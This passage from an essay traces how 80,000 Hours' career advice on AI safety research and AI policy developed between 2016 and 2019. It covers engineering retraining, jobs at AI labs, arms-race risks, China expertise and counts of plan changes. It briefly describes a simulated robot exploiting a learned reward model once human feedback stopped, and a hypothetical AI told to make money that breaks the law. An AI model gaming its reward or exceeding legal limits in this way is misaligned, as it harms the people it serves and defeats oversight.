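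- *Q-learning*, in which a program learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and picks the best. They built DQN, the method DeepMind had used for Atari games, and some refinements of it.
- *Policy gradients*, in which a program directly adjusts how likely it is to take each action, making the successful ones more frequent. They built three of these, known as A2C, PPO and DDPG.

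Each algorithm took them between two and ten days. They tested it first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. They stopped work on some versions once those more or less worked, but kept improving their version of PPO until it performed nearly as well as the one OpenAI had published.

They also learned from PPO why this work is frustrating. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he and his housemate spent a week on a single fault. They turned one setting up as far as it would go, saw no effect, and realised that a function in Google's TensorFlow software was silently failing to pass on the information the program needed to learn. Even then, their scores lagged behind OpenAI's because of how OpenAI prepared the images from the games, for instance by turning them grey and combining successive frames. These details made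 more difference than the real bugs had.

OpenAI hired him as an engineer, and MIRI also offered him a job. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics behind machine learning. He admitted that his knowledge was still shaky after six weeks and that he had got through his interviews without a firm grasp of some of the basics.

### How far the case generalises

Wiblin and Harris introduced the episode by contrasting Ziegler's six weeks with the six years his doctorate might have taken, and presented Olsson's guide as a way for others to copy the pair's success. Ziegler was more cautious when Wiblin asked whether other people could do it as quickly. He said it was hard to tell because few had tried, and that he expected it to take somewhat longer by default.

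He had several advantages that a typical reader lacked. He could afford a couple of months without a salary, and had a housemate who would program with him for up to 12 hours a day. The head of the team he wanted to join had told him what to study. OpenAI's safety team was just starting to grow, and he became its first research engineer. Olsson thought luck had played a huge part in her career too, because she happened to leave her doctorate when OpenAI needed people like her.

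A less obvious difficulty is that Ziegler had already passed the old test. He had a computer science degree from MIT, and his undergraduate research, on proving mathematically that a file system would never lose data, had helped get him into a machine learning doctorate at Stanford, from which he took leave after two weeks. His case shows that somebody who could have done a top doctorate may not need to finish one, or even do much of it. It is much weaker evidence about a competent programmer whom Stanford would have turned down.

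The comparison with a six-year doctorate is also uneven, because a doctorate trains people to choose their own research questions, whereas Ziegler was mostly implementing other people's ideas. He hoped to move towards his own research later, and both he and Olsson thought a doctorate could still make sense for someone who had a clear project or needed close supervision.

Olsson was more optimistic than Ziegler about how many people could follow them. She tentatively guessed that most software developers could make a similar move, and saw finding the time and freedom to retrain as one of the main obstacles. Neither had figures, but Ziegler knew of a couple of good engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and given up because they found machine learning too frustrating. Nobody could say whether the chance of success was one in two or one in fifty, because nobody knew how many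 people had tried the route and failed.

The advice was still good for anyone who could spare the time, because they would lose little if they failed. Ziegler recommended spending a couple of days trying to replicate a paper, which would show most people whether they could stand the work. Someone who then put in 200 hours and got no job would have lost a few weeks but gained a skill that other employers wanted.

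### Why engineers became useful

The change was partly due to the kind of research people were doing. Some early safety work was close to pure mathematics. MIRI studied, among other things, decision theory, which asks how an ideal agent should choose, and Leike thought the natural preparation for MIRI's work on highly reliable agents was a doctorate in logic. Programmers can contribute little to such questions until someone turns them into something to build.

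Then more researchers began to assume that advanced AI might develop from existing machine learning methods. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk, presented a new research agenda based on the possibility that future general systems would have much in common with current ones. If so, researchers could study some of the problems experimentally.

One such experiment was a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind, which Leike and Ziegler both described to 80,000 Hours. The researchers wanted a simulated robot, essentially one hopping leg, to do a backflip. Because it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, they showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like one. They used several hundred of these answers to train a neural network to predict the person's preferences, and trained the robot to score well on those predictions.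 They found that this failed if the person stopped giving answers too early, because the robot began making movements that were not in the network's training data, and the network scored them confidently but wrongly.

Someone has to write the software for this research, run it many times and work out why it fails. Ziegler estimated that about three-quarters of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. When he joined OpenAI, he took over some of this work from Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to think about their ideas. The team, by then about six people, also had work for an engineer who knew no machine learning, such as building a website to collect human judgements or making experiments run faster.

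Olsson distinguished between questions with an established method and questions without one. Her team worked on images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a program misclassify them. Many researchers agreed on how to measure progress on that problem, so an engineer could start contributing quickly. Adding engineers would not help with questions that had no method yet. She also said that her team was short of people with time to train newcomers. A popular guide can worsen that kind of shortage by sending more newcomers.

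So engineering became another route alongside the doctorate. DeepMind still usually wanted its research scientists to have doctorates. 80,000 Hours later judged, in *AI safety technical research career review*, that leading research was probably more valuable in general than contributing to it, though a person's fit for the role mattered most.

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people did not need to know as much about AI safety as the guide implied. The second point is slightly odd, because Olsson's only condition about safety was an interest in it, and she had told readers not to worry about the subject while practising. But the guide still discussed the jobs alongside safety research and used its vocabulary, so a good programmer who had read none of that research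 might have concluded that they had more to learn before applying.

### Jobs at the companies building AI

Many of the jobs in this advice were at companies trying to build very capable AI. A person who joined one to learn the trade might help it build such AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem.

Wiblin's 2017 profile did not mention this. He described DeepMind as probably the largest and most advanced group developing general machine intelligence, and listed it and OpenAI among organisations that "would be good places to work". He warned that careless policy research and advocacy could do harm, but gave no similar warning about jobs at the companies. Batty placed both DeepMind and OpenAI in the top tier for internships.

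The worry that ordinary work on AI's capabilities could do harm seems to have first come up in 80,000 Hours' technical careers advice in the March 2018 interview, when Leike raised it. Wiblin had asked when a researcher should switch from mainstream questions to safety. Leike replied that people were often in too much of a hurry to switch, and that some avoided capabilities work because of this worry. He thought such concerns were "overemphasized" and that people should concentrate on building career capital.

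The figures in the 2017 profile give him some support. If the world spent over a hundred times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe, one extra person added proportionally far less to capabilities work than to safety work. Someone who spent five years on ordinary machine learning and the next five on safety could therefore easily do more good than harm. But this assumes that the person does switch, and high pay and interesting colleagues are reasons not to. It also treats every capabilities job as average, when someone on a small team at a leading laboratory might speed up progress much more than the average researcher. The two kinds of work can also be hard to separate. Leike said that learning from human preferences, which he researched, was useful in the short term simply for solving problems that had been difficult before.

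In November 2018, Wiblin asked Ziegler and Olsson whether people who cared about safety did much good by taking capabilities jobs at these companies. He did not ask whether such jobs could do harm. Ziegler thought it helped to have more people in a company thinking about the issue, but that working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson said more bluntly that working somewhere while caring about safety in the abstract was "not an impact plan". She could imagine good plans, such as becoming an expert on how organisations make safe decisions and then rising to a position of power. In her guide, however, she mentioned research engineering jobs outside safety as another option, and cautioned only that they would probably be harder to get.

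80,000 Hours discussed the issue more fully in *Anonymous advice*, published in October 2022, after the period covered here (Hilton, 2022, in the Portuguese translation, *Conselhos anônimos*). The article acknowledged that many ways of pursuing a career in safety research involve advancing AI's capabilities. 80,000 Hours had asked people whose work it respected whether readers should take such roles. It published 11 replies without names and warned that some might contradict its own advice.

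80,000 Hours then used the replies in a career review of the leading AI companies, first published in June 2023. A cross-posted version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, judged these jobs among the best ways to build career capital in AI. But it weighed this against the risk of doing substantial harm, and told readers they should probably avoid some roles altogether. The further reading in Olsson's guide now begins with a warning that working at a leading lab might cause harm, which was almost certainly added later.

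## What did it tell people who wanted to work on AI policy?

In his 2017 profile, Wiblin described two kinds of policy work. Policy researchers, mostly in universities and think tanks, work out what governments and companies should do about AI. They need strong analytical skills but almost never the highest level of technical skill. Practitioners carry out policies in a government, an international body or a company, and rely more on social skills. Wiblin told readers who were already qualified for long-term research to go straight into it, at a place like the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. He advised everyone else to look for work on current AI issues, perhaps in a think tank or the military. If they couldn't find any, he suggested they take the job that would most improve their skills and contacts, and wait.

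Wiblin suggested that researchers work at FHI, two institutes in Cambridge, Allan Dafoe's group at Yale, DeepMind, OpenAI or a few other places. His suggestions for practitioners were broader, ranging from the White House science office to the European Commission, because it was unclear which bodies would end up making AI policy. He advised them to be opportunistic and to move if a change in politics favoured a different agency. He admitted that AI was a small part of what most of these bodies did, so readers might spend years building expertise and connections that turned out to be irrelevant. Many of the jobs would at least put them in a good position to work on pandemics or nuclear security.

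Wiblin warned that policy work can easily do more harm than good, mainly because it could encourage an arms race. Someone who tells a government that AI could give it an advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, may persuade it to speed up, and the rivals may then do the same. People can also discredit the field with poor analysis or sensational claims. He advised people to be cautious and discuss their plans in detail with experts. Experts would catch most exaggerations and technical mistakes, but they could help less with the arms race, since in 2017 they had little experience of how governments respond to warnings about advanced AI.

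### Brundage's guide

Miles Brundage worked on energy policy in Washington before he moved into AI policy and joined FHI. His June 2017 guide is longer and more practical than Wiblin's few pages. Brundage defined AI policy broadly, to include a company's choice about whether to publish its research as well as laws.

Brundage's guide has changed since 2017, but some of the original text is easy to recognise. It includes the remark that OpenAI did not exist two years earlier and the warning about harm, which is almost word for word the same as in Wiblin's profile. The links to interviews from 2018, the advice that US citizens should start with a different article, and a reading from 2022 were added later. The guide confidently recommends jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI only in areas such as safety, policy and security. That restriction is probably a later addition too, because Wiblin had called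 both companies good places to work without limiting this to particular areas.

Brundage divided AI policy into two kinds. *Short-term policy* deals with problems society already has, such as algorithms that discriminate, or who is liable when a driverless car crashes. *Long-term policy* deals with problems that will arise, or become much worse, only when AI is far more advanced. He estimated, without giving a count, that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable future systems, and concluded that long-term policy was much more neglected. Neglect alone doesn't prove that there is much useful work to do, though Brundage also expected larger benefits from long-term policy because the stakes were higher and the ideas less developed.

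He didn't think the division was very solid, since some long-term problems might arrive sooner than people expected. He also saw advantages in starting with a short-term problem. People can be surer that the problem is real and that they are helping, and they gain experience that may be useful later.

Brundage argued for working on long-term questions without delay because opinions might harden, progress could be sudden, and governments and companies could take a long time to put solutions into practice. These reasons support starting research early even if nobody can use the results for years, but they apply better to some questions than to others. For example, countries might need a decade to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas a company can change its rules on publishing research in a week.

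Brundage's sample questions show how much was still unsettled. One was whether AI developers should agree in advance on what counts as a risky deployment, and which such agreements would be enforceable. He pointed out that even a system that shares its user's aims might cause trouble. For example, one told to make money might break the law in ways nobody foresaw during testing.

He discussed a possible answer when 80,000 Hours interviewed him that June. He worried that a company or country afraid of losing its lead would skimp on safety. Developers could agree that anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to accept safety monitoring, so that being careful would be in each developer's own interest. He stressed that he hadn't fully worked out the idea. He thought some coordination was possible because fairly few organisations had most of the skill and computing power.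 Technical research would help too, since developers have less reason to skip a safety measure that takes few resources.

Brundage listed four kinds of role: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting others. He recommended that people with research experience strongly consider research, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected advocacy to become more important later, if a solution needed the support of many groups. Putting research first was sensible. People without a worked-out proposal can do little more than alarm a government, so this order would have avoided some of the harm that Wiblin warned about.

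### Preparing for jobs that barely existed

Brundage wanted readers to know a little about many subjects and a lot about at least one. He suggested law, economics, political science and philosophy, among others, and noted that the field had too few experts on national security. Undergraduates could combine computer science with politics or economics. He recommended reading roughly three AI papers a week until the reader could pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. Readers also needed to meet people, because much of the best analysis was unpublished and some jobs were never advertised.

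He suggested getting practical experience through government internships, political campaigns, and fellowships that place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. British readers could work for a member of parliament or join the civil service's fast-track scheme. He was particularly keen for AI researchers to move into policy, because few people there had a strong technical background.

In an appendix to the guide, Beckstead suggested that smart people who were very interested in the questions and could direct their own work might spend between 50 and 500 hours on one of them to see whether they could make progress. That is about one to twelve weeks of full-time work, far less time than a degree takes. He added that skill at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less so for researchers.

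The main obstacle was a shortage of jobs. Wiblin told Brundage that he often met very capable people who wanted to do this work but could find few places to apply. Brundage advised them to look widely and, if necessary, to start in a related field such as technology policy. He compared the shortage with technical safety research, where doubts about future jobs had put off some graduate students about three years earlier, but leading laboratories were hiring by 2017.

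The comparison was too hopeful for researchers. According to *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career review with details from December 2021, research jobs had until recently been very hard to get for anyone who could not quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Policy positions could absorb hundreds of people. Readers who trained for research in 2017 may therefore have faced several years of rejection, while those who went into government had more places to apply.

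Wiblin also asked how people could avoid rising through government only to end up on a committee that had no say over AI. Brundage advised leaving a committee that was losing its relevance and joining a more important one. His own examples show how difficult that could be. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops and published a major report on AI. By June 2017 the new Trump administration had not nominated a director for the office, and Brundage could no longer recommend it as the place to go.

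### How talk of a race can start one

Dafoe directed FHI's Center for the Governance of AI, where almost a dozen people worked. He discussed the arms race in much more detail in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Like Brundage, he thought the field was about where technical safety had been two years before, and he said the field was struggling to match talented people with problems that suited them.

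Dafoe explained that countries can begin an arms race because of what they believe about each other. Even a government that doesn't see AI as a strategic weapon has to worry if it thinks another government does. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Media and national security experts around the world took this seriously, but Putin had apparently said it off the cuff on television, while giving Russian students feedback on their science projects. Dafoe said that Putin also promised to share Russia's AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, but far fewer people reported that. He concluded that people should be very careful about how they discuss an AI race, since talking about one can make it more likely.

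Dafoe also thought that AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. In 1946, American officials who wanted international control of atomic energy tried to identify the steps that a country would take only if it wanted a bomb, so that inspectors could concentrate on them. AI has no obvious equivalent of these steps, because a system built for one task can often be used for a dangerous one, and its economic value gives every country a strong reason to develop it.

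Readers who doubted that superintelligence was coming soon could still find reasons in the interview to work on policy. Dafoe argued that existing AI, with more data, sensors and computing power, could cause extreme problems without any further scientific progress. Authoritarian governments have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, an order that autonomous weapons would carry out. Better analysis of satellite and undersea data might reveal where countries hide their nuclear submarines. A country that could no longer rely on those submarines to retaliate would have more reason to launch its missiles early in a crisis. He also named mass unemployment and a world economy in which a few countries protect their own giant AI companies. If he was right, the distinction between short-term and long-term policy was even weaker than Brundage thought, and people who worked on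 current systems might be dealing with some of the largest risks.

### The case for Washington

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published an article by Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI who by then specialised in advising people on AI policy careers. 80,000 Hours argued in its summary at the time that the US government was likely to be a key actor in how advanced AI developed. The main danger it described was a race to the bottom, in which developers cut back on safety to get ahead of each other. Everyone might be better off if all developers were careful, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. Governments could encourage such a race or prevent it, and 80,000 Hours expected better results if more officials understood AI and cared about its long-term effects.

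80,000 Hours thought there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in AI policy. It addressed Americans in particular, especially those who could get into a leading graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It called the path "high-risk, high-reward" and warned that people who took it might have little social impact over their whole careers.

| | Brundage's guide, June 2017 | Bowerman's article, January 2019 |
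|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | People in any country, with advice for both Americans and Britons | Americans, ideally with a top graduate degree |
| Preferred work | Research on long-term questions, for those with research experience | Building expertise for US policy roles |
| Main institutions | FHI, Cambridge, DeepMind, OpenAI and think tanks, with government agencies as less certain options | The US government |
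| Main reason | The field had few good proposals | Government needed people who understood AI |

So within two years the emphasis had moved from working out good policies to having people in government who could act on them. In an article excerpted on Giving Compass, a website for donors, Bowerman reported little sign that governments were engaging with the more speculative long-term risks, which may be one reason for the change. The shortage of research jobs probably mattered too, since organisations with a handful of vacancies could not take hundreds of 80,000 Hours readers.

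The full article is on the 80,000 Hours site in a version revised in July 2023, so its details are weaker evidence of what readers saw in 2019. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates how much money officials control by dividing a federal budget of $1.2 trillion by the number of people at each level, and gets $425 million a year for each of about 4,000 political appointees. The correct result is $300 million. The $425 million figure comes from the 2022 budget of $1.7 trillion, which appears only in a footnote, so someone must have updated the table and left the old budget in the text. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the method counts the same money several times, because appointees and the officials below them can't all control it. The averages are also a poor guide to influence over AI, which may depend more on who drafts a rule than on who has the largest budget.

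The revised article bases the claim about hundreds of people on an estimate. 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, which would take about 200 entrants if one in ten reaches a senior post. The target of 20 and the one-in-ten rate are both guesses. At that rate, about 180 of the 200 would never reach a senior post.

### The bet and its odds

Those who do become senior also have to be in the right office at the right time. In the revised article, 80,000 Hours also said that they must know what to do and that AI must have large potential benefits or dangers. Countries and companies must be able to coordinate with each other, but not so easily that they would have done it anyway. There must also be moments when a decision fixes the course of events for a long time. 80,000 Hours thought these conditions were unlikely to be met together, and expected the typical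 person on this path to have little impact. It still recommended the path because a few people might have an enormous impact.

80,000 Hours could reduce some of these risks by recruiting more people. If 20 officials work in different departments, one of them will probably be near an important decision. But recruiting more people wouldn't reduce the risks that all of them share. If no single decision turns out to matter much, all 200 entrants will have been wrong about the main reason for entering, however well they chose their jobs.

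80,000 Hours also had doubts about whether an official who cared about the long term would make better decisions than a talented colleague who did not. However, federal employees said they had helped more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting good ones. This is encouraging, because an official may be able to recognise a bad proposal without knowing the ideal policy. But 80,000 Hours had not checked their stories, and people tend to remember their own work favourably.

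This advice also carried the risk of encouraging an arms race. In 2017 Brundage had told 80,000 Hours that he was wary of governments taking the lead on AI, because they might come to see it even more as a matter of national security. A campaign to bring AI experts into the US government might have that effect, particularly if they worked in defence. 80,000 Hours included a section on avoiding harm in the 2019 article, and in the current version it warns that some kinds of government involvement could make a race to the bottom worse. But officials can do little about this if their superiors want a race, and 80,000 Hours warned readers that they might have to carry out plans they disagreed with.

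By 2023, 80,000 Hours generally recommended an AI policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, because the companies were likely to matter more in the near future and had fewer senior staff. It expected people to be able to move from a company into government fairly easily, but gave less attention to whether those people would be independent enough to regulate their former employers.

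### Becoming a China specialist

80,000 Hours also wanted non-Americans to work in policy. *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) added "China specialists" to the priority paths 80,000 Hours was preparing to publish. China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but few people in effective altruism knew much about the country. Todd and Brian Tse thought the path would suit people better at the humanities than at quantitative subjects.

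The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, includes later edits but still says the Chinese plan came out "last summer". It suggests that 10 to 20 people should develop real expertise over the next few years. It defines expertise as at least three years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. These people could advise Western organisations, do research, or work on government policy towards China. To find them, perhaps 30 or more people would need to try the path seriously.

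80,000 Hours did not want anyone to promote effective altruism to the Chinese public, because first impressions are hard to undo and the government might blacklist an organisation that seemed to be trying to start a social movement. In early translations, the Chinese term for "effective altruism" also implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and one possible term for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

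Readers who wanted to become specialists could study at a university in China, work for a technology company there, or apply for one of two prestigious scholarships in Beijing. 80,000 Hours estimated that full-time students could learn conversational Chinese in 6 to 18 months, and Todd advised them to live in China and speak only Chinese if possible.

This created a problem for anyone who also wanted to follow Bowerman's advice. 80,000 Hours warned that a background in China, and possibly even a visit, could rule someone out of some Western government jobs. Its article on US policy now says that having many close friends who are foreign citizens can make it harder to get a security clearance, especially if their country is considered hostile to the United States. A student who learned Chinese the way Todd recommended would probably make such friends. Some readers therefore had to choose between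 understanding China and staying eligible for every US government job, years before they could know which would be more useful.

In *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), 80,000 Hours reported that more people had been exploring the area since its 2018 guide. It did not say in the introduction how many had found work.

### Where the experts ended up

In its policy advice, 80,000 Hours was betting that people who built expertise early would be in a position to influence important decisions by governments or companies. Some of the people it interviewed or held up as examples have since gained influence, though mostly outside government.

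Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a small team there that advises the company on the safety and governance of its most advanced AI. The team contributed to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks from such systems. Garfinkel, whose criticisms of the classic AI risk arguments 80,000 Hours published in 2020, was acting director of Dafoe's old centre by the end of 2021. Helen Toner worked in consulting and at Open Philanthropy, then moved to Beijing to study China and AI. She later helped build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which became a leading Washington think tank on technology and national security.

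Toner's career most closely matches the advice of the period, since she combined knowledge of China with a position from which she could inform American policy. All three careers support the general idea that early expertise can become valuable. They are weaker evidence for the advice to enter government, and 80,000 Hours chose two of them as examples because they had succeeded. A fair test would also have to include people who took a policy degree or a job in Congress and never worked on AI.

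It is also too early to judge most of those who acted on Bowerman's article. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in the autumn of 2019 and then joined the government would have about five years of experience by 2026. If reaching a senior post takes 10 to 15 years, that person would still be in the middle ranks.

80,000 Hours still makes much the same bet, but now explains more clearly why the timing matters. *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) describes "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes new laws possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody can become an expert in six weeks, so only people who already have knowledge and connections can influence a law made that quickly. The example also shows that a crisis can lead to sweeping powers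 before anyone has had time to think them through.

Even people who prepare early may not know where to be when a chance to influence policy comes. *The US AI policy landscape* says it is still hard to predict when and where the key decisions will happen, a difficulty Wiblin also had in 2017. However, 80,000 Hours has changed its mind about what is scarce. Brundage favoured research because there were few good proposals, but *AI policy in the US government* says that carrying out policy is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas. It also warns that many government roles are partisan, so a person's options depend on which party is in power, and that officials are more likely to do harm by accident than people in most other AI governance careers.

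## How did AI's place in the advice grow, and how many people acted on it?

Between 2016 and 2019, 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice from good careers in general to a short list of roles, with two AI roles at the top. It also counted the people who changed their plans because of it, so some figures exist for how many acted on the AI advice.

### From earning to give to priority paths

In their 2011 lecture, Todd and MacAskill argued for earning to give and then discussed careers that might do even more good, such as research, advocacy and government. Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that he had never thought earning to give was typically the best choice, but it was the idea the BBC reported.

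At the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours still named earning to give first among the unusual options it recommended, and working on AI second. It said its job was to help talented graduates in their twenties "find satisfying careers with a big social impact", which could mean almost any career. But it also wrote that it aimed to relieve shortages of people rather than of money, and one of the most pressing shortages it had identified was in technical AI safety research.

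One of its examples was Michael Page, a lawyer who gave away most of his income. An 80,000 Hours article on shortages of people prompted him to leave the law sooner than he otherwise would have, and he became a manager at CEA, 80,000 Hours' umbrella body. He later advised OpenAI on policy, then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Within a few years he had moved from earning to give to building up the movement and then to AI policy, and 80,000 Hours' own emphasis had shifted in much the same way.

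80,000 Hours taught workshops to over 2,000 people in 2016. It stopped them in February 2017 and put two full-time staff on one-to-one advice, according to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017). One reason was an experiment with its specialist articles. At the end of the AI problem profile, it offered help to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety. About 3,000 people a month saw the page, and one or two of them were excellent candidates for advice. 80,000 Hours found that an hour spent advising people like these achieved more than an hour of workshops.

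That year 80,000 Hours also drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, which included several roles it had paid less attention to before, such as AI policy, AI strategy and China expertise. Technical AI safety was its largest focus, because it thought this was the most urgent area where it could contribute. It hired Bowerman to work full-time on AI policy. If he succeeded, generalist advisers could refer people to specialists like him in each of the main fields.

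80,000 Hours found that some of its keenest readers were still going into consulting or technology start-ups, because its career guide had told them to build career capital first. It now thought most people who cared about its top problems should enter a priority path directly or go to graduate school. In 2019, Todd gave the example of someone who could join a leading think tank on AI policy but was considering working at the accounting firm PwC first. He thought the think tank was better even for career capital.

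### The 2018 list and the key ideas page

In August 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article on the careers it thought had the highest impact. The organisation's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80000_Hours (2018), in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, called it perhaps the most important article of the year and summarised its ten priority paths:

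1. AI policy and strategy
2. Technical AI safety research
3. Making grants in the top problem areas
4. Working in effective altruism organisations
5. Operations management in those organisations and in ones working on global catastrophic risks
6. Global priorities research
7. Biorisk strategy and research
8. Becoming a China specialist
9. Earning to give in quantitative trading
10. Research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

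The article also listed five broader categories, which 80,000 Hours thought would give almost every graduate at least one good option. Earning to give came last, for people who weren't suited to any of the other four. 80,000 Hours described the ten paths as extremely competitive, so they were for far fewer people.

In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) wrote that it aimed to relieve the worst shortages of skills in the world's most pressing problems. By the end of that year, it no longer described its purpose as helping graduates find satisfying careers. It listed AI first among five such problems, alongside biorisk, global priorities research, building effective altruism and better decision-making in institutions. Its typical "tier 1" applicant, one of the most promising fifth of those who asked for advice, had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities and wanted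 to move into AI safety.

The career guide suited such people badly. It opened with articles on job satisfaction and on giving away 10% of one's income. In an appendix to the review, 80,000 Hours (2019) wrote that its main introduction should probably begin with extinction risk, longtermism or how to choose a problem. In 2019, it replaced the guide with the key ideas page, which ran to more than 20,000 words. It had published its lists of problems and priority paths in 2018 as part of the same project, and called them its most important advice. 80,000 Hours has rewritten the page repeatedly, so the 2018 lists are the best evidence of how it prioritised AI when the page appeared.

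### What organisations said they needed

80,000 Hours chose its priority paths partly by surveying leaders of effective altruism organisations. About 30 leaders took part in 2017, and it surveyed a similar group in 2018. In 2017 they said their organisations would pay $3.6 million for three more years of a senior employee's time, or $1.2 million a year, and $1.2 million for three years of a junior employee's time, or $400,000 a year. In 2016, when 80,000 Hours asked about their most recent hire, the average answer was $130,000 a year.

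The leaders also wanted more people with specialist skills, but these sums were for staff in general, so they can't show whether an AI researcher was worth more than an operations manager. Even so, 80,000 Hours relied heavily on the 2017 figures to value the biggest career changes it had caused, whatever the field.

There are good reasons to doubt the figures. The leaders did not have to pay the sums they named, and 80,000 Hours assumed an ordinary salary of $70,000 in a related calculation. If an organisation valued a junior employee at $400,000 a year, it could have raised its pay until more people applied. If it didn't, the obstacle was probably something other than money.

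80,000 Hours came to a similar view. The 2018 answers were close to those of 2017, but after discussing them it decided that it should have been more sceptical, especially about the value of recent hires. It had given too little thought to the time senior staff spend hiring and managing new people, which offsets much of the benefit. It added warnings to the published results. It also regretted the phrase "talent gaps", which had caused confusion. A reader who heard about a talent gap in AI safety could easily suppose that any capable person would get a job there. 80,000 Hours proposed that people instead name the particular skills in short supply.

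In a separate survey, Bowerman asked 134 people in the community what stopped them from entering AI policy. The main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. 80,000 Hours judged the survey only moderately useful and thought that interviews with experts might have taught it more. But the result supported writing practical guides, which 80,000 Hours could do.

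### Points for changing plans

80,000 Hours recorded a plan change when someone said they had changed their career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. It found these people through surveys on its website and by asking those it advised. It then scored each change by how much extra good it expected the change to do, allowing for the chance that the person would have made the change anyway.

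Until 2017 the scores were 0.1, 1 and 10. In its review that year, 80,000 Hours split the top category because some changes seemed a hundred times as valuable as others. In 2018 it stopped tracking the lowest category.

- A 1-point change was originally meant to equal persuading one more typical person to take the Giving What We Can pledge.
- Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety usually scored 10 points. The person had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a 100-point position.
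- Moving into a promising job in a priority path, such as AI strategy research at FHI or OpenAI, scored 100 points.
- A score of 1,000 points was for something about ten times better still.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point changes | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| 10-point changes | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| 100-point changes | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000-point changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New points in total | 1,084 | 2,211 | 1,713 |

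The totals are a little lower than those calculated from the rows, because 80,000 Hours added only the difference when it upgraded a change from 10 points to 100, and it took points away when somebody did not follow through.

The total fell by 23% in 2018, mainly because the 2017 total had included one person's 1,000-point change. Without that change, the total would have risen by 31%. 80,000 Hours also missed its target of 2,200 points. It had estimated only a 25 to 50% chance of recording another such change in 2018, so it was not surprised. In 2017, it had valued this change at $20 million in donations, over a third of the estimated value of everything it had ever recorded, with a plausible range from $700,000 to $60 million. Because the total depends so much on a guess about one person's career, it is a poor guide to whether a year went well.

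The fall had other causes. An adviser was unexpectedly away for more than six months, which probably lowered the total by 100 to 300 points. 80,000 Hours removed several survey requests from its website, and the number of people who filled in a survey dropped from 6,680 to 3,909. It also thought it had become stricter about what deserved 10 points. More worryingly, it could not rule out that its advice was leading fewer people to change course.

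The number of 100-point changes rose from two to ten. But these usually took several years to develop, so they mostly resulted from work done before 2018.

### How many people moved into AI

In its December 2016 review, 80,000 Hours reported that its technical career review had received more than 8,000 views. It had identified 46 people who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of its work. All of them had studied a relevant technical subject and were concerned about existential risks. A machine learning researcher affiliated with FHI agreed to mentor them. Two people had found jobs, one at a leading company trying to build human-level AI and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

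AI was still a small part of 80,000 Hours' results. Of the 32 career changes it scored at 10 points in 2015 and 2016, two were into AI safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study in machine learning. Half were moves to effective altruism organisations, and a quarter involved earning to give or very rich donors.

By the end of 2017, AI was the largest category. More than 15 people were aiming to do technical safety research and had reached graduate school because of 80,000 Hours, often at leading laboratories. One had published a paper on AI safety, and three were working on their own. Five others had turned towards AI policy or strategy, two of them from inside government. Others had taken operations and management jobs at AI research organisations.

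The figures for 2016 (46 people) and 2017 (15 people) don't give a growth rate, because the first group wanted to enter the field and the second had started training for it. Most of those who acted on the technical advice were still years from doing their own research. 80,000 Hours estimated that 40% of the people behind its main plan changes in 2017 were already having an impact, down from 72% in 2016, when fewer had chosen research.

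Technical plan changes then declined in 2018 because 80,000 Hours raised its standard for recommending the path. In 2015, it had told readers they should be able to get into a top-20 doctoral programme. In early 2018, some leading people in AI safety said the standard should be closer to the top three. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten but remained unsure. It admitted that some people it had advised in 2017 were following the old standard, and that it wasn't confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch. Most were studying machine learning, so they could still go into engineering, policy or a well-paid job. But they were making five- or six-year plans based on a threshold that 80,000 Hours could have checked with the same experts a year earlier.

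Bowerman advised 46 people on AI policy in 2018, about a fifth of everyone 80,000 Hours advised that year. Under the original weighting, his advice and ordinary advice both produced 0.3 points per hour. A revised weighting that gave the largest changes more credit put his advice at 0.7 and ordinary advice at 0.4, so his advantage may have been due to one or two people with high scores. The job board also helped some people find work at DeepMind and at FHI's Center for the Governance of AI.

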